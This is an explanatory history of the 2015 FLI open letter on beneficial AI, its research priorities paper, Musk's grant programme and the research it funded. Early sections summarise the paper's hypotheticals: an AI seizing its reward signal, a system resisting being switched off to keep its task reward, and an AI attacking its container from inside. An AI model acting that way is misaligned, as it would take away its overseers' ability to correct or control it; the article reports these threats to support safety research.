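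Suppose the learner has a million yes-or-no settings, so H is 2 to the power of one million, and the designer wants at most one error in a thousand with 99.9% confidence. The formula gives about 693 million examples. It also assumes that new cases resemble the training data, which stops being true when the car first drives in a snowstorm. Russell and colleagues call the sample sizes "prohibitively large" and the usual assumptions somewhat unrealistic.

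For much more capable systems, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" adds the problem of a program that rewrites itself. Suppose a program may act only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it is about to build a successor with the same rule. To approve the successor, it has to rely on the successor's proofs. But Kurt Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot justify that reliance in the obvious way if the successor reasons as powerfully as it does. The paper leaves open whether anyone can overcome this problem and whether other verification methods would share it.

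**Validity** is the question of whether the specification was any good, or "Did I build the right system?" Verifying a system means proving a theorem of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The theorem can be true and the system still bad, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. Russell and Norvig's textbook gives an example of a wrong ψ. A robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can catch this mistake, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the specification against, so it is hard to see how anyone could guarantee benefits in the sense the authors wanted.

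A vacuum cleaner with a badly specified goal is a nuisance, but its owner can unplug it. With more capable systems, the same mistake does more harm and a correct specification is harder to write. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" notes that translating the whole body of law literally into a machine's goal was far beyond anyone's ability, and would work badly anyway, because lawmakers assume that people with ordinary values will interpret the law. A sophisticated system trained by reward might find that the easiest way to get a high reward is to take over the reward signal, as a pupil might hack the school's computer to change his marks. The paper compares this to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Its suggestions include Russell's own inverse reinforcement learning, and research on whether a concept that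 a system has learned in familiar situations would still hold in radically new ones.

**Security** means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system. The paper mentions Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software, disclosed in 2014, that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. An attacker who got into a driverless car through a bug like that could steer it anywhere, however well the car drives itself. The paper also cites a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, for hardware and software that would block many such attacks. The authors expected attackers to use AI too.

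In the long term, the AI system could itself be the attacker. If the problems of validity and control remain unsolved, the authors write, it may be useful to build "containers" for systems that might behave badly outside them. A container's designers would have to defend against attacks from inside as well as outside. If it is too hard to build one that would hold any system, the authors suggest designing a particular system and its container together. They are unsure whether AI will make security easier or harder overall, since it could help attackers but also help remove the bugs attackers rely on.

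**Control** covers what people can do after something has gone wrong: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The short-term example is a car handing the wheel back to its driver. The car may meet roadworks it cannot handle while the driver is reading, so someone has to work out how much warning he needs, how the car can tell whether he is ready, and what it should do if he isn't.

The long-term problem is that a capable system may have a reason to stop people from taking back control. Suppose a system scores 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if someone switches it off first. Preventing the switch-off is then worth up to 10 points, even if nobody programmed the system to protect itself. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the document attached to the letter, calls systems that do not resist in this way "corrigible" and suggests that designers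 could achieve this through the choice of scores. Awarding 10 points for being switched off as well would remove the reason to resist, but the system would then have no reason to keep its off-switch working. If the award were even slightly too high, it would have a reason to get itself switched off. No such machine existed in 2015, but the puzzle was small and well defined, which shows that people could start work on at least some long-term questions.

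"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" ends its section on control with its most controversial topic, the intelligence explosion. It quotes the 2009 panel's "overall skepticism" about the idea, along with the panel's wish for more research, and proposes that researchers "extend or critique" the work of groups such as MIRI.

### Who signed

CSER counted just over 70 signatories on 11 January 2015, and The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers* reported hundreds the next day. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, an undated story from the early coverage, reported more than 1,000. The editor of AAAI's AI Magazine gave the number as nearly 7,000 when the magazine printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its Winter 2015 issue. Russell,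 Dewey and Tegmark (2016) put it at over 8,000 in the version of their paper posted in February 2016, and the total on FLI's site eventually reached 11,251.

Anyone could sign. The magazine's editor wrote that the 7,000 signatories included many AAAI Fellows, and that they described themselves as, among other things, computer scientists, journalists, teachers, students, artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals. FLI did not publish a breakdown, so the large totals are a poor guide to what AI researchers thought.

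AI Magazine printed about 110 of the letter's early signatories, and the first 35 are nearly all AI researchers or founders of AI companies. Besides people who attended the Puerto Rico conference, they include the deep learning researchers Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, and senior people at Facebook, Microsoft and IBM. This gave the letter much wider support in the field than the conference had. Sutton and Andrew Ng are not among the printed names, though either could have signed later.

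Several signatories said publicly that they didn't think superintelligence was close. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *What risks does artificial intelligence pose?* (2015) that AI able to threaten society was "likely still some way off". He joked that for the last 30 or 40 years researchers had been predicting it was 30 or 40 years away, and said he would still give the same answer. He thought climate change and the financial crisis were more urgent, and within AI he worried more about autonomous weapons and jobs.

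Selman, who had helped with both the letter and the paper, told Popular Science that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us" (*An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). He argued that some problems get so much harder as they grow that adding resources barely helps, so a system with far more computing power need not become far more capable. He thought a few people should study whether an intelligence explosion was possible even in principle, much as theoretical physicists calculate the effects of some cosmic disaster.

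Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, signed the same four paragraphs as Russell, although the two disagreed about superintelligence. In 1994 Etzioni and Daniel Weld, who also signed the letter, had argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe, and the research priorities document quotes them. Etzioni's 2016 article in MIT Technology Review, *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, blamed Bostrom for much of the public's alarm. Russell, whose name came first on the letter, co-wrote a reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Etzioni had not gone back on anything he signed in 2015.

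Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose job was to study existential risk, shared the doubts about timing held by people like Etzioni. He wrote that human-level AI was "decades away at least" according to most experts, and perhaps centuries. He wanted research to start early because he thought the work would take that long. So a signatory's guess at the date is a poor measure of how seriously he or she took the danger.

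### What a signature showed

Etzioni's signature supports the main objection to the letter, which is that almost anyone could have signed it, so the names are weak evidence of concern about existential risk. Someone who thought superintelligence impossible could still want research on driverless cars and unemployment. Suppose a fifth of the researchers FLI approached were worried about superintelligence, and that 90% of them and 70% of the others signed. Then about 24% of the signatories would be worried, compared with 20% of everyone FLI approached. These figures are made up, but with wording this broad the two signing rates must have been fairly close.

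FLI's volunteers did not claim otherwise at the time. Krakovna told Popular Science that they wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people". Selman said the purpose was to calm the public and raise near-term concerns. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that Musk signed for a different reason, quoting him as saying that "AI safety is important". Russell and colleagues exaggerated slightly when they described the signatures as being "in support of the research priorities outlined here". The letter refers to their paper only as a source of examples, and many of the thousands who signed had probably not read its pages on self-modifying programs.

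The objection would be conclusive if signing had carried no risk to a researcher's reputation, but it may have carried a small one. The paper objects that people had called its agenda "anti-AI", and a Washington think tank later called the agenda's supporters Luddites. FLI replied in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that it did not want to slow AI research down. In *Research priorities for artificial intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of the letter, one reader recalled asking Bengio in 2014 about the ethics of machine learning, and Bengio asked if he was a reporter. If researchers were that wary, a public signature meant a little more than the letter's text suggests, though it was still evidence of willingness to discuss the subject, not of fear about extinction.

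Defenders of the letter can reply that its breadth mattered because it made the subject respectable. In 2009 the AAAI panel's group on loss of control wanted to reassure the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. In 2015 AAAI's president signed a letter whose attached paper recommended research on containment, corrigibility and the intelligence explosion, and AAAI's own magazine printed both. The paper cites at least eight works written or co-written by MIRI researchers, whose work was not usually cited alongside mainstream AI research in 2015. A doctoral student who wanted to work on the off-switch problem could now show a supervisor a paper by Russell and a list of signatories that included Hinton, LeCun and Bengio. Etzioni and Walsh would probably not have signed a letter about extinction, and Selman might not have either.

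I find no conflict between the objection and this reply.

The signatories' names were useful to a student because they were famous, whatever they thought about superintelligence. The evidence that the letter itself helped is weaker, because the subject was also gaining respectability in other ways. Horvitz had already persuaded Stanford to study loss of control in 2014, and AAAI held its first workshop on AI and ethics in January 2015, the same month the letter came out.

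The 2015 open letter's vague wording probably brought in people who disagreed with each other, but letters with specific demands also collected many signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* page lists 34,378 signatures for the autonomous weapons letter and 31,810 for the 2023 letter on pausing AI. Both made specific demands, and each has about three times as many signatures as the 2015 open letter.

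### The headlines

The letter was milder than news coverage in January 2015 suggested. It contains no pledge and nothing about coordination, but CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) reported that the signatories had pledged to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond human control. The story began with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that could enslave humanity, although Statt added that it was decades away.

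The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was nearly the opposite of the truth, since the signatories had recommended "expanded research". The story was more accurate and mentioned jobs and disease. But under the subheading "Rampant AI", the reporter quoted the letter's line about systems doing what we want, then Hawking's warning from December that AI could end the human race. This made an engineering requirement sound like an order to a rebellious machine. Gizmodo's headline was *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans*.

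Other outlets were more careful. The news agency AFP used the headline *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015). Its reporter listed loss of control alongside autonomous weapons and liability for driverless cars, though these topics come from the attached paper, not the letter. The University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015) kept to the letter's own words.

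Much of the drama in the press coverage came from Musk and Hawking. They are 37th and 46th on the printed list of signatories, behind dozens of AI researchers, but reporters already had alarming quotations from both. Popular Science's writer complained that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who helped write the letter. He called the letter "pretty bloodless" and accused journalists of lying to their readers. Krakovna told him she was alarmed that reporters had focused on superintelligence.

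He was right about the text, but he went too far in presenting superintelligence as a side issue for FLI. Its founders had started it because they worried about risks on that scale, and the paper they circulated has several pages on superintelligence. On 15 January Musk announced his $10 million for research and talked about outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The writer added an update to his article, admitting that he had "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence".

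## How did Elon Musk's $10 million become 37 research grants?

Elon Musk pledged $10 million to FLI on 15 January 2015, four days after FLI published its open letter and ten days after the end of the Puerto Rico conference, where he had spoken. By 1 July FLI had run a competition with nearly 300 entries and chosen 37 research teams. It set aside about $6 million of the pledge for them and kept the other $4 million for later. Open Philanthropy, then called the Open Philanthropy Project, added $1,186,000 because it thought FLI would otherwise have to reject good proposals.

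### The pledge

*Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes Musk's reason for the donation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money that day. Musk's reading of the researchers' open letter was generous, since the letter never mentions safety.

FLI later gave the same account in its July press release, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), which said the researchers' widespread agreement had moved Musk to pay for the programme. But Musk had been calling AI a threat to humanity since 2014, and CSER (2015) described him as one of its advisers when it welcomed the gift. The letter probably affected when he gave the money more than how dangerous he thought AI was. It also let him present the money as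 something AI researchers had asked for.

The pledge was about 450 times what FLI had spent in 2014, and FLI had no paid staff to distribute the money. Its volunteers still moved quickly. On 22 January FLI posted its own notice of the gift, Galef's *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (2015), and published a request for proposals, a public call for research applications with rules and deadlines.

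### The rules

The call was much blunter than the letter, which researchers could sign without knowing what worried FLI. In the call, FLI wrote of "humans being replaced on the job market and perhaps altogether", and warned applicants that creating human-level AI might be the last big event in human history.

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered two kinds of grant. Project grants, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, were for small groups to work on one focused question for up to three years. Centre grants, of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million, were to start a research centre on AI policy, which could pass some of the money to other institutions. FLI expected to spend about half the total on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education.

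Reviewers were to judge each proposal on its topic and its likely impact. The topic had to be making AI more robust or beneficial, as opposed to more capable. A proposal to make a face-recognition program more accurate would fail, but one to make it detect when a photograph is unlike anything in its training data could pass. FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI greatly surpassed its abilities at the time. Work on a near-term problem counted if solving it was likely to be a first step towards solving a long-term problem.

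Impact meant expected good per dollar. FLI told reviewers to look for a high product of the chance of success and the importance of succeeding, so a project unlikely to succeed could still win a grant if success would matter enough. For example, a project with a 10% chance of solving a problem worth 100 points scores 10, while a project with a 90% chance of solving a problem worth 10 points scores 9.

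FLI did not want to pay for work that other funders would support anyway. It wrote that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) or DARPA, and vice versa. It expected some applicants to relabel their usual research. FLI called this "fishing for money" in its answers to applicants' questions, *An International Request for Proposals*, and promised not to fund such proposals and to stop funding any it discovered later.

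Almost anyone could apply, from any country. Applicants did not need an academic post for the first stage, and they never needed credentials or earlier publications on the subject, though reviewers would consider qualifications. FLI said it wanted to encourage people to enter areas they had not had the chance to work in.

FLI also limited overhead, the part of a grant that a university keeps for its general costs, to 15%, so its money paid for more research. Suppose a university normally adds 55% to the direct cost of research. A project with $217,000 of salaries, travel and equipment would then cost a federal funder about $336,000. The same project would cost FLI about $250,000, and the university would have to cover the difference or do without it.

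FLI chose the winners, but a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid them. In such a fund, a charity holds the money and makes grants on the recommendation of the donor or its representative. The foundation's staff dealt with the universities' accounting, which probably suited FLI because it was run by volunteers.

Winners of multi-year grants had to report every year, and a committee could then raise, cut or end their funding.

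### From nearly 300 applications to 37

Most of the dates come from Kumar's *Grants Timeline* (2016). The others come from the call for proposals and Open Philanthropy's account of the competition.

| Date in 2015 | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 January | Musk announces his pledge |
| 22 January | FLI publishes the call |
| 1 March | Deadline for short initial proposals |
| About 21 March | FLI invites the best applicants to write full proposals |
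| 17 May | Deadline for full proposals |
| Late June | The review panel meets |
| 1 July | FLI announces the winners |
| 1 September | The grant period starts |

The first stage was meant to be easy. Applicants for a project grant submitted a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget of up to 200 words and a CV. Nearly 300 applied within 38 days. Those FLI invited to continue had eight weeks to write a detailed budget and a research plan of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre.

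Outside experts then reviewed the full proposals in confidence. FLI did not name them but said they were mostly professors, with some from industry, working in AI, law and economics. A panel of scientists used the reviews to rank the proposals and adjust budgets. Daniel Dewey of FHI, who had co-written the research priorities document, did much of the work of running the competition.

Open Philanthropy became involved before it had committed any money. The charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures had created it, and in March 2015 it named AI as a priority. Its programme officer, Howie Lempel, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Amodei also joined the review panel, where he argued for 11 proposals that, as far as Open Philanthropy could tell, would not otherwise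 have reached the second round. Ten of them did, and four of those won grants, according to a follow-up review that Open Philanthropy published in April 2017. If its impression is correct, about one in nine of the winning proposals would have been rejected in the first round without Amodei's support.

On 1 July, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 teams had been "recommended for funding". They were only recommended because the donor-advised fund still had to check that it could legally pay them. Most of the teams worked in computer science, on subjects such as learning what people want by observing them. Others worked on law, economics, weapons or policy.

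### Why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000

According to Open Philanthropy's account on GiveWell's website, *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), its staff decided after the first round that $6 million was too little for all the promising proposals. Around May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million. In late June they attended the panel's meeting, where they chose a final amount that would let FLI fund every proposal the panel judged to be among the strongest.

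Part of the difficulty was a condition on Musk's gift that FLI pay out his $6 million at $2 million a year for three years. Applicants could ask for one, two or three years of money, and usually wanted about the same amount each year.

Suppose FLI had given $0.6 million of the first year's $2 million to one-year projects and the other $1.4 million to three-year projects. The three-year projects would need $1.4 million in each of the next two years, which would leave $0.6 million unspent each time. FLI would spend $4.8 million of the $6 million in that round, leaving $1.2 million unspent. Each dollar given to a one-year project leaves two more dollars unspent, and each dollar per year given to a two-year project leaves one.

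Open Philanthropy's money did not have this condition, so it could pay for short projects while Musk's money paid for long ones. Its staff also suggested that a number of applicants spread their budgets over more years without increasing the total, and many accepted. For example, the leader of a one-year project that needed $90,000 could take $30,000 a year for three years instead. Lempel helped redesign the budgets of about ten projects.

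Open Philanthropy's larger purpose was also field-building, or spending to bring people, institutions and standing to a research area. It considered FLI's grants the first set explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety. It wanted academics who applied to feel that their time had been well spent, and it worried that talented people might lose interest in the subject if they were rejected. In 2017 it gave another reason, which was that it could expect FLI to give a possible funder more say in the process than an outsider.

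It was pleased with most of what it saw. It thought many of the proposals were of high quality, especially given the short deadlines and the unusual topic. It thought the panel was strong and had chosen on merit, without favouring either university researchers or the existing AI safety groups. It also liked that people with different backgrounds would try different approaches, since nobody could know which line of research would be useful once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous.

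It is less certain how much difference the extra money made. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought FLI was very unlikely to have funded the additional projects without its grant. By 2017 it was less sure. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute, but it now thought FLI might have funded some of them anyway by making other grants smaller. It also thought that eight winners (not necessarily the same eight) would probably have done similar work without the competition. These eight came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with limited money, and many of them already cared about AI risk.

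Lempel concluded that taking part had been worth the money. He was less confident that it had been worth his time.

### What it criticised

After the first round, FLI emailed the finalists, "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget". It predicted "a much higher success rate for $250k projects than for $500k projects", and a further large improvement for projects of $100,000. FLI reasoned that, with so many good proposals, the final reviewers would rather approve many small projects than a few large ones.

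The advice was candid, but it came after people had drafted their budgets around FLI's advertised maximum of $500,000 per project grant. Someone who had hoped for $300,000 now had to write up to 15 pages for perhaps $100,000. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing, although none of those it spoke to did.

Others withdrew between the rounds, including some from leading institutions whose proposals Open Philanthropy considered strong. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets was partly to blame, and that this might help explain why so few of the winning projects involved deep learning, the technique that was then transforming AI. But it never discussed their reasons with the people who withdrew. Another possible explanation for the lack of deep learning is that it needed a lot of computing power, and FLI had said it could not pay for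 expensive equipment or computing facilities.

The pressure to keep budgets low seems to have worked. In 2017 Open Philanthropy was surprised to find that many of the projects lasted three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost.

Open Philanthropy also criticised how hastily the competition was run. Applicants were unsure which research was eligible, and some did not know whether they should negotiate the 15% limit on overhead with their universities. Open Philanthropy thought that more planning, a slower schedule and advice from people who had run competitions in AI would have prevented some of this confusion. Winners also had trouble planning, because FLI had to issue its three-year grants as a series of one-year grants. Professors need their university's approval to hire a doctoral student for three years, and that is harder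 to get with one year of funding.

Open Philanthropy's most serious complaint was about FLI's candour. Before choosing the finalists, FLI wanted to know roughly how much Open Philanthropy might give. To help Open Philanthropy decide, FLI polled the reviewers and sent it an estimate of the number of high-quality first-round proposals. Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals themselves and found "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than the estimate implied.

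They blamed the relationship. FLI was their partner in choosing good research, which gave it a reason to point out weak proposals, but it was also asking them for money, which gave it a reason to keep quiet. They did not accuse FLI of dishonesty, and FLI had shown them every proposal and all the panel's written reports. They also admitted their own mistake in not telling FLI that they wanted more time to review the press release. FLI's staff read the account before GiveWell published it, so its tone may be gentler than the conversations were.

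Open Philanthropy first expressed concern about the grant winners in the 2017 review. It had become more worried that some researchers might describe their ordinary work as AI safety and then carry on as before. FLI had promised not to fund relabeled work, but reviewers cannot easily tell from a proposal what an applicant would have done without the money.

### Who knew whom

Open Philanthropy disclosed many connections between its staff and the applicants. Dewey was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, a GiveWell analyst who took part in decisions about the grant. Beckstead and five applicants had worked for FHI or been associated with it. Two proposals came from MIRI, whose former director, Luke Muehlhauser, by then worked for GiveWell, and whose current director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Another two came from the Centre for Effective Altruism,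 where Beckstead was a trustee. One applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. The copy of the write-up on Open Philanthropy's own site has no section on these ties.

Some grants went to people and institutions with ties to FLI. Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi, who were on its advisory board, both won grants. The largest award went jointly to FHI, where Dewey worked, and CSER, which Tallinn had also co-founded.

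None of this shows that anyone won unfairly. The field was tiny, and excluding everyone with a friend at FLI, FHI, MIRI or GiveWell would have excluded many of the people who had thought most about the subject. Outside reviewers also assessed the proposals. But GiveWell's account describes no rule for keeping people out of decisions about their colleagues, and Open Philanthropy had so many ties to the insiders that it is not an ideal source on whether the panel treated insiders and outsiders alike.

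### How much each team got

If FLI received 300 applications, it funded 12% of them. Dividing the planned $7 million by 37 gives a mean of about $189,000, but one large award raises that figure. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) put the joint award to FHI and CSER at £1 million. That was roughly $1.5 million at the time, the most that FLI had offered for a centre. The other 36 teams therefore averaged about $153,000, much nearer the bottom than the top of the advertised range.

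Published funding totals vary. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 make $7,186,000, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) rounded to $7 million. The $11 million in the headline of FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* instead combines Open Philanthropy's grant with Musk's full $10 million pledge.

Some later accounts put the first round at $6.5 million. The most likely reason is that $7 million was a plan for the next three years, and the total could shrink afterwards. The fund could be unable to pay a winner, and the committee could cut a project or end it early after a yearly report. If $6.5 million is right, about $0.7 million of the combined budget went unspent, which a few short or interrupted projects would explain.

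### What the other $4 million paid for

FLI intended to spend the rest of Musk's pledge on whichever research areas turned out to be most promising. In 2015 it told the finalists by email that it hoped to offer follow-up grants "in the near future", but it did not open another round until 20 December 2017. Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 mainly to run a request for proposals on technical AI research, and its description of the grant seems to fit this round.

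The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) narrowed the new round to research on making artificial general intelligence safe and beneficial. Applicants had to address this goal directly or explain why their work was a necessary step towards it. FLI chose this focus because many more funders and research groups had entered AI safety since 2015, but most worked on problems with current systems and their near-term successors. It expected to spend about 70% of the money on computer science and related fields.

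FLI kept the two stages and the 15% limit on overhead. It dropped the centre grants and lowered the expected size of a project grant to between $50,000 and $400,000, closer to what most winners had received in 2015. It also added a criterion for involving researchers outside North America and Europe.

Grants were harder to win in this round. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) states that 181 teams requested a total of $47 million. FLI had $2 million, or 4% of that amount, and funded ten teams, or 5.5% of applicants. Conn's *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (2018) lists the awards. They ranged from $78,289, for a guide to utility functions by James Miller of Smith College, to $276,000 each for Allan Dafoe's programme on the governance of AI and Marcus Hutter's mathematical study of the control problem. Hutter, at the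 Australian National University, was the only winner based outside North America and Europe.

Conn wrote that both rounds were part of Musk's original $10 million. Together they account for $8 million of it.

### Did Musk pay all of it?

The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* credits Musk with paying for its first grant programme but gives no amount. The institute's tax filings, which ProPublica summarises, combine the contributions of all donors.

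| Year | Contributions | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,106,459 | $1,704,686 |
| 2016 | $3,290,120 | $2,713,185 |
| 2017 | $2,304,798 | $1,952,106 |
| 2018 | $2,719,565 | $2,991,793 |
| 2019 | $2,382,596 | $1,278,585 |
| 2020 | $481,825 | $468,809 |

Contributions from 2015 to 2019 add up to $12.8 million. Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000 of this for the first round. Its list of grants also shows general support of $100,000 in 2017, $250,000 in 2018 and $100,000 in 2019. That leaves about $11.2 million from everyone else. Musk could therefore have paid the full $10 million only if all the other donors, including Tallinn, gave no more than about $1.2 million between them over the five years.

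The yearly amounts are better evidence than the total. FLI received more than $2 million in each of the five years and less than $0.5 million in 2020, which is consistent with five yearly payments of $2 million from Musk plus smaller gifts from other people. The first three payments would match the condition on his gift.

This isn't proof, because other donors could have produced the same totals. Also, because of the donor-advised fund, money that went straight to the foundation in Silicon Valley might not appear in FLI's accounts. For 2018, at least, the accounts do seem to include the grants. FLI's annual report put that year's spending at $3 million, mostly for the ten new teams, and the tax filing has almost exactly the same figure.

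If Musk did make a fifth payment of $2 million, FLI had not yet spent it on a third round. FLI had about $2.3 million in assets at the end of both 2019 and 2020, so it may still have been holding the money. Or Musk may never have paid the last instalment. FLI's published totals don't show which happened.

The money is also hard to trace from Musk's side. Quartz examined the Musk Foundation's filings in 2020 and found that large sums had gone into donor-advised funds, which don't have to disclose which donor's money paid for a particular grant. Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) reports that Musk gave FLI another $4 million through his foundation in 2021. This gift is separate from the $4 million that FLI held back in 2015, half of which it had already awarded in 2018.

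## What research did the 2015 grants produce?

The 2015 grant winners wrote several dozen papers in their first year, organised workshops and taught new university courses. Oxford and Cambridge used the largest grant to open a small policy centre. The best-known papers are about how a machine could work out what people want. Two of the winners later helped develop the method that AI companies use to train chatbots, but they did that work as OpenAI employees.

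### What the money went to

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page describes nearly all of the projects. FLI recommended 32 grants for projects, one for a centre, and four for conferences and education. The table groups them by subject, with recommended amounts rounded to the nearest $100,000.

| Subject | Grants | Money | What the projects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what people want | 5 | $0.7m | Inferring goals from behaviour, predicting an operator's decisions |
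| Giving machines ethical rules | 3 | $0.7m | Moral judgement, side effects of plans |
| Robustness and security | 6 | $1.1m | Unfamiliar situations, overconfidence, hostile data |
| Explanation | 1 | $0.2m | Robots that describe what they did |
| Formal theory and verification | 4 | $0.6m | Corrigible agents, mathematical proofs about software |
| Self-improving and self-policing agents | 3 | $0.3m | Systems that rewrite themselves or watch one another |
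| Forecasting and strategy | 4 | $0.3m | When advanced AI might come, and what to work on first |
| Economics and markets | 3 | $0.5m | Tax in an automated economy, trading programs |
| Law, weapons and codes of ethics | 3 | $0.4m | Liability, human control of weapons |
| Policy centre | 1 | $1.5m | Long-term AI policy |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.4m | Workshops, a summer school, a summit on work |

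Some projects could go in a different row. The study of trading programs, for instance, is about robustness as well as economics. The awards add up to about $6.7 million, so part of the gap between the $7 million FLI announced and the $6.5 million in later accounts existed from the start.

Computer science received a little over half the money, as FLI had planned. FLI had expected to spend about 15% on education, but education and conferences together received about 7%. One of the smallest awards, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, which later surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, wrote that this award and $8,700 from FHI would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

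### Inferring goals from behaviour

Stuart Russell had recommended inverse reinforcement learning in Puerto Rico, and several projects used it. The programmer begins with a list of goals a person might have and gives each one a probability. When the person does something, the program works out how likely someone with each goal would have been to do it. It then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

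new probability of a goal = old probability × chance that someone with this goal would act this way ÷ the sum of these products for all the goals

Suppose a program infers what a man wants for lunch from where he goes. It starts with equal probabilities for doughnuts and salad. It assumes that a man who wants doughnuts goes to the doughnut shop 95% of the time, and a man who wants salad goes there 5% of the time. After one visit to the doughnut shop, the program gives a 95% probability that he wants doughnuts. After two visits, the probability is 99.7%. A robot that buys his lunch would then choose doughnuts.

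But perhaps the man wants to eat salad and gives in to temptation whenever he walks past the shop. Owain Evans, a researcher at Oxford, won a grant of nearly $230,000 to work on this problem. The usual algorithms assumed that people plan perfectly and always act on their plans. In his proposal, Evans cited procrastination, addiction and impulsive behaviour as evidence against this. People also make mistakes because they don't know things, such as that a restaurant has closed.

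In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans and two colleagues added false beliefs and weakness of will to the program's model of the person. In the lunch example, the model might include a 40% chance that a man who prefers salad gives in and eats doughnuts. After one visit to the doughnut shop, the program would then put the probability that he prefers doughnuts at only 70%, and after two visits at 85%. If he starts taking a longer route that avoids the shop, the program should strongly favour salad, because a man who preferred doughnuts would have no reason to avoid it. The researchers also gave volunteers the same kind of evidence and found that people allow for such weaknesses when they judge what someone wants.

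Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone can't show which weaknesses to include. A man who visits the doughnut shop might love doughnuts and plan well, or hate them and plan so badly that he always does the opposite of what he wants. Both descriptions fit everything he does, and the simpler one isn't necessarily true. A programmer therefore has to make some assumptions about how people think, and more data won't correct them if they are wrong.

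Evans's team also wrote an online textbook on the method. Evans later turned to language models and in 2021 co-wrote TruthfulQA, a test of whether the models repeat common falsehoods.

### Robots that know they don't know

Russell won the largest project grant, $342,727, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*. He proposed a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning", and in 2016 he and three Berkeley colleagues presented one in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The paper's first author was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student.

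Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues wanted to fix two faults in the ordinary method of teaching a robot a person's goals. A robot that copies those goals might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should learn to make coffee for the person. The method also assumes that the person ignores the robot and acts as well as possible, although people who want help often go out of their way to show what they want. The researchers therefore described a game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on.

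In their main example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1. The robot doesn't know θ and treats all values as equally likely. The person moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so the person likes paperclips slightly more. If the person ignores the robot, the best choice is to make two paperclips, which are worth 1.04, while one of each is worth 1. But the robot then infers that θ is between 0.5 and 1, takes the average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. These are worth only 46.8, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. The person does better by making one of each, which gives up 0.04 but shows the robot that both matter about equally. The total is then 51 instead of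 47.84. Teaching the robot this way gives a higher total whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

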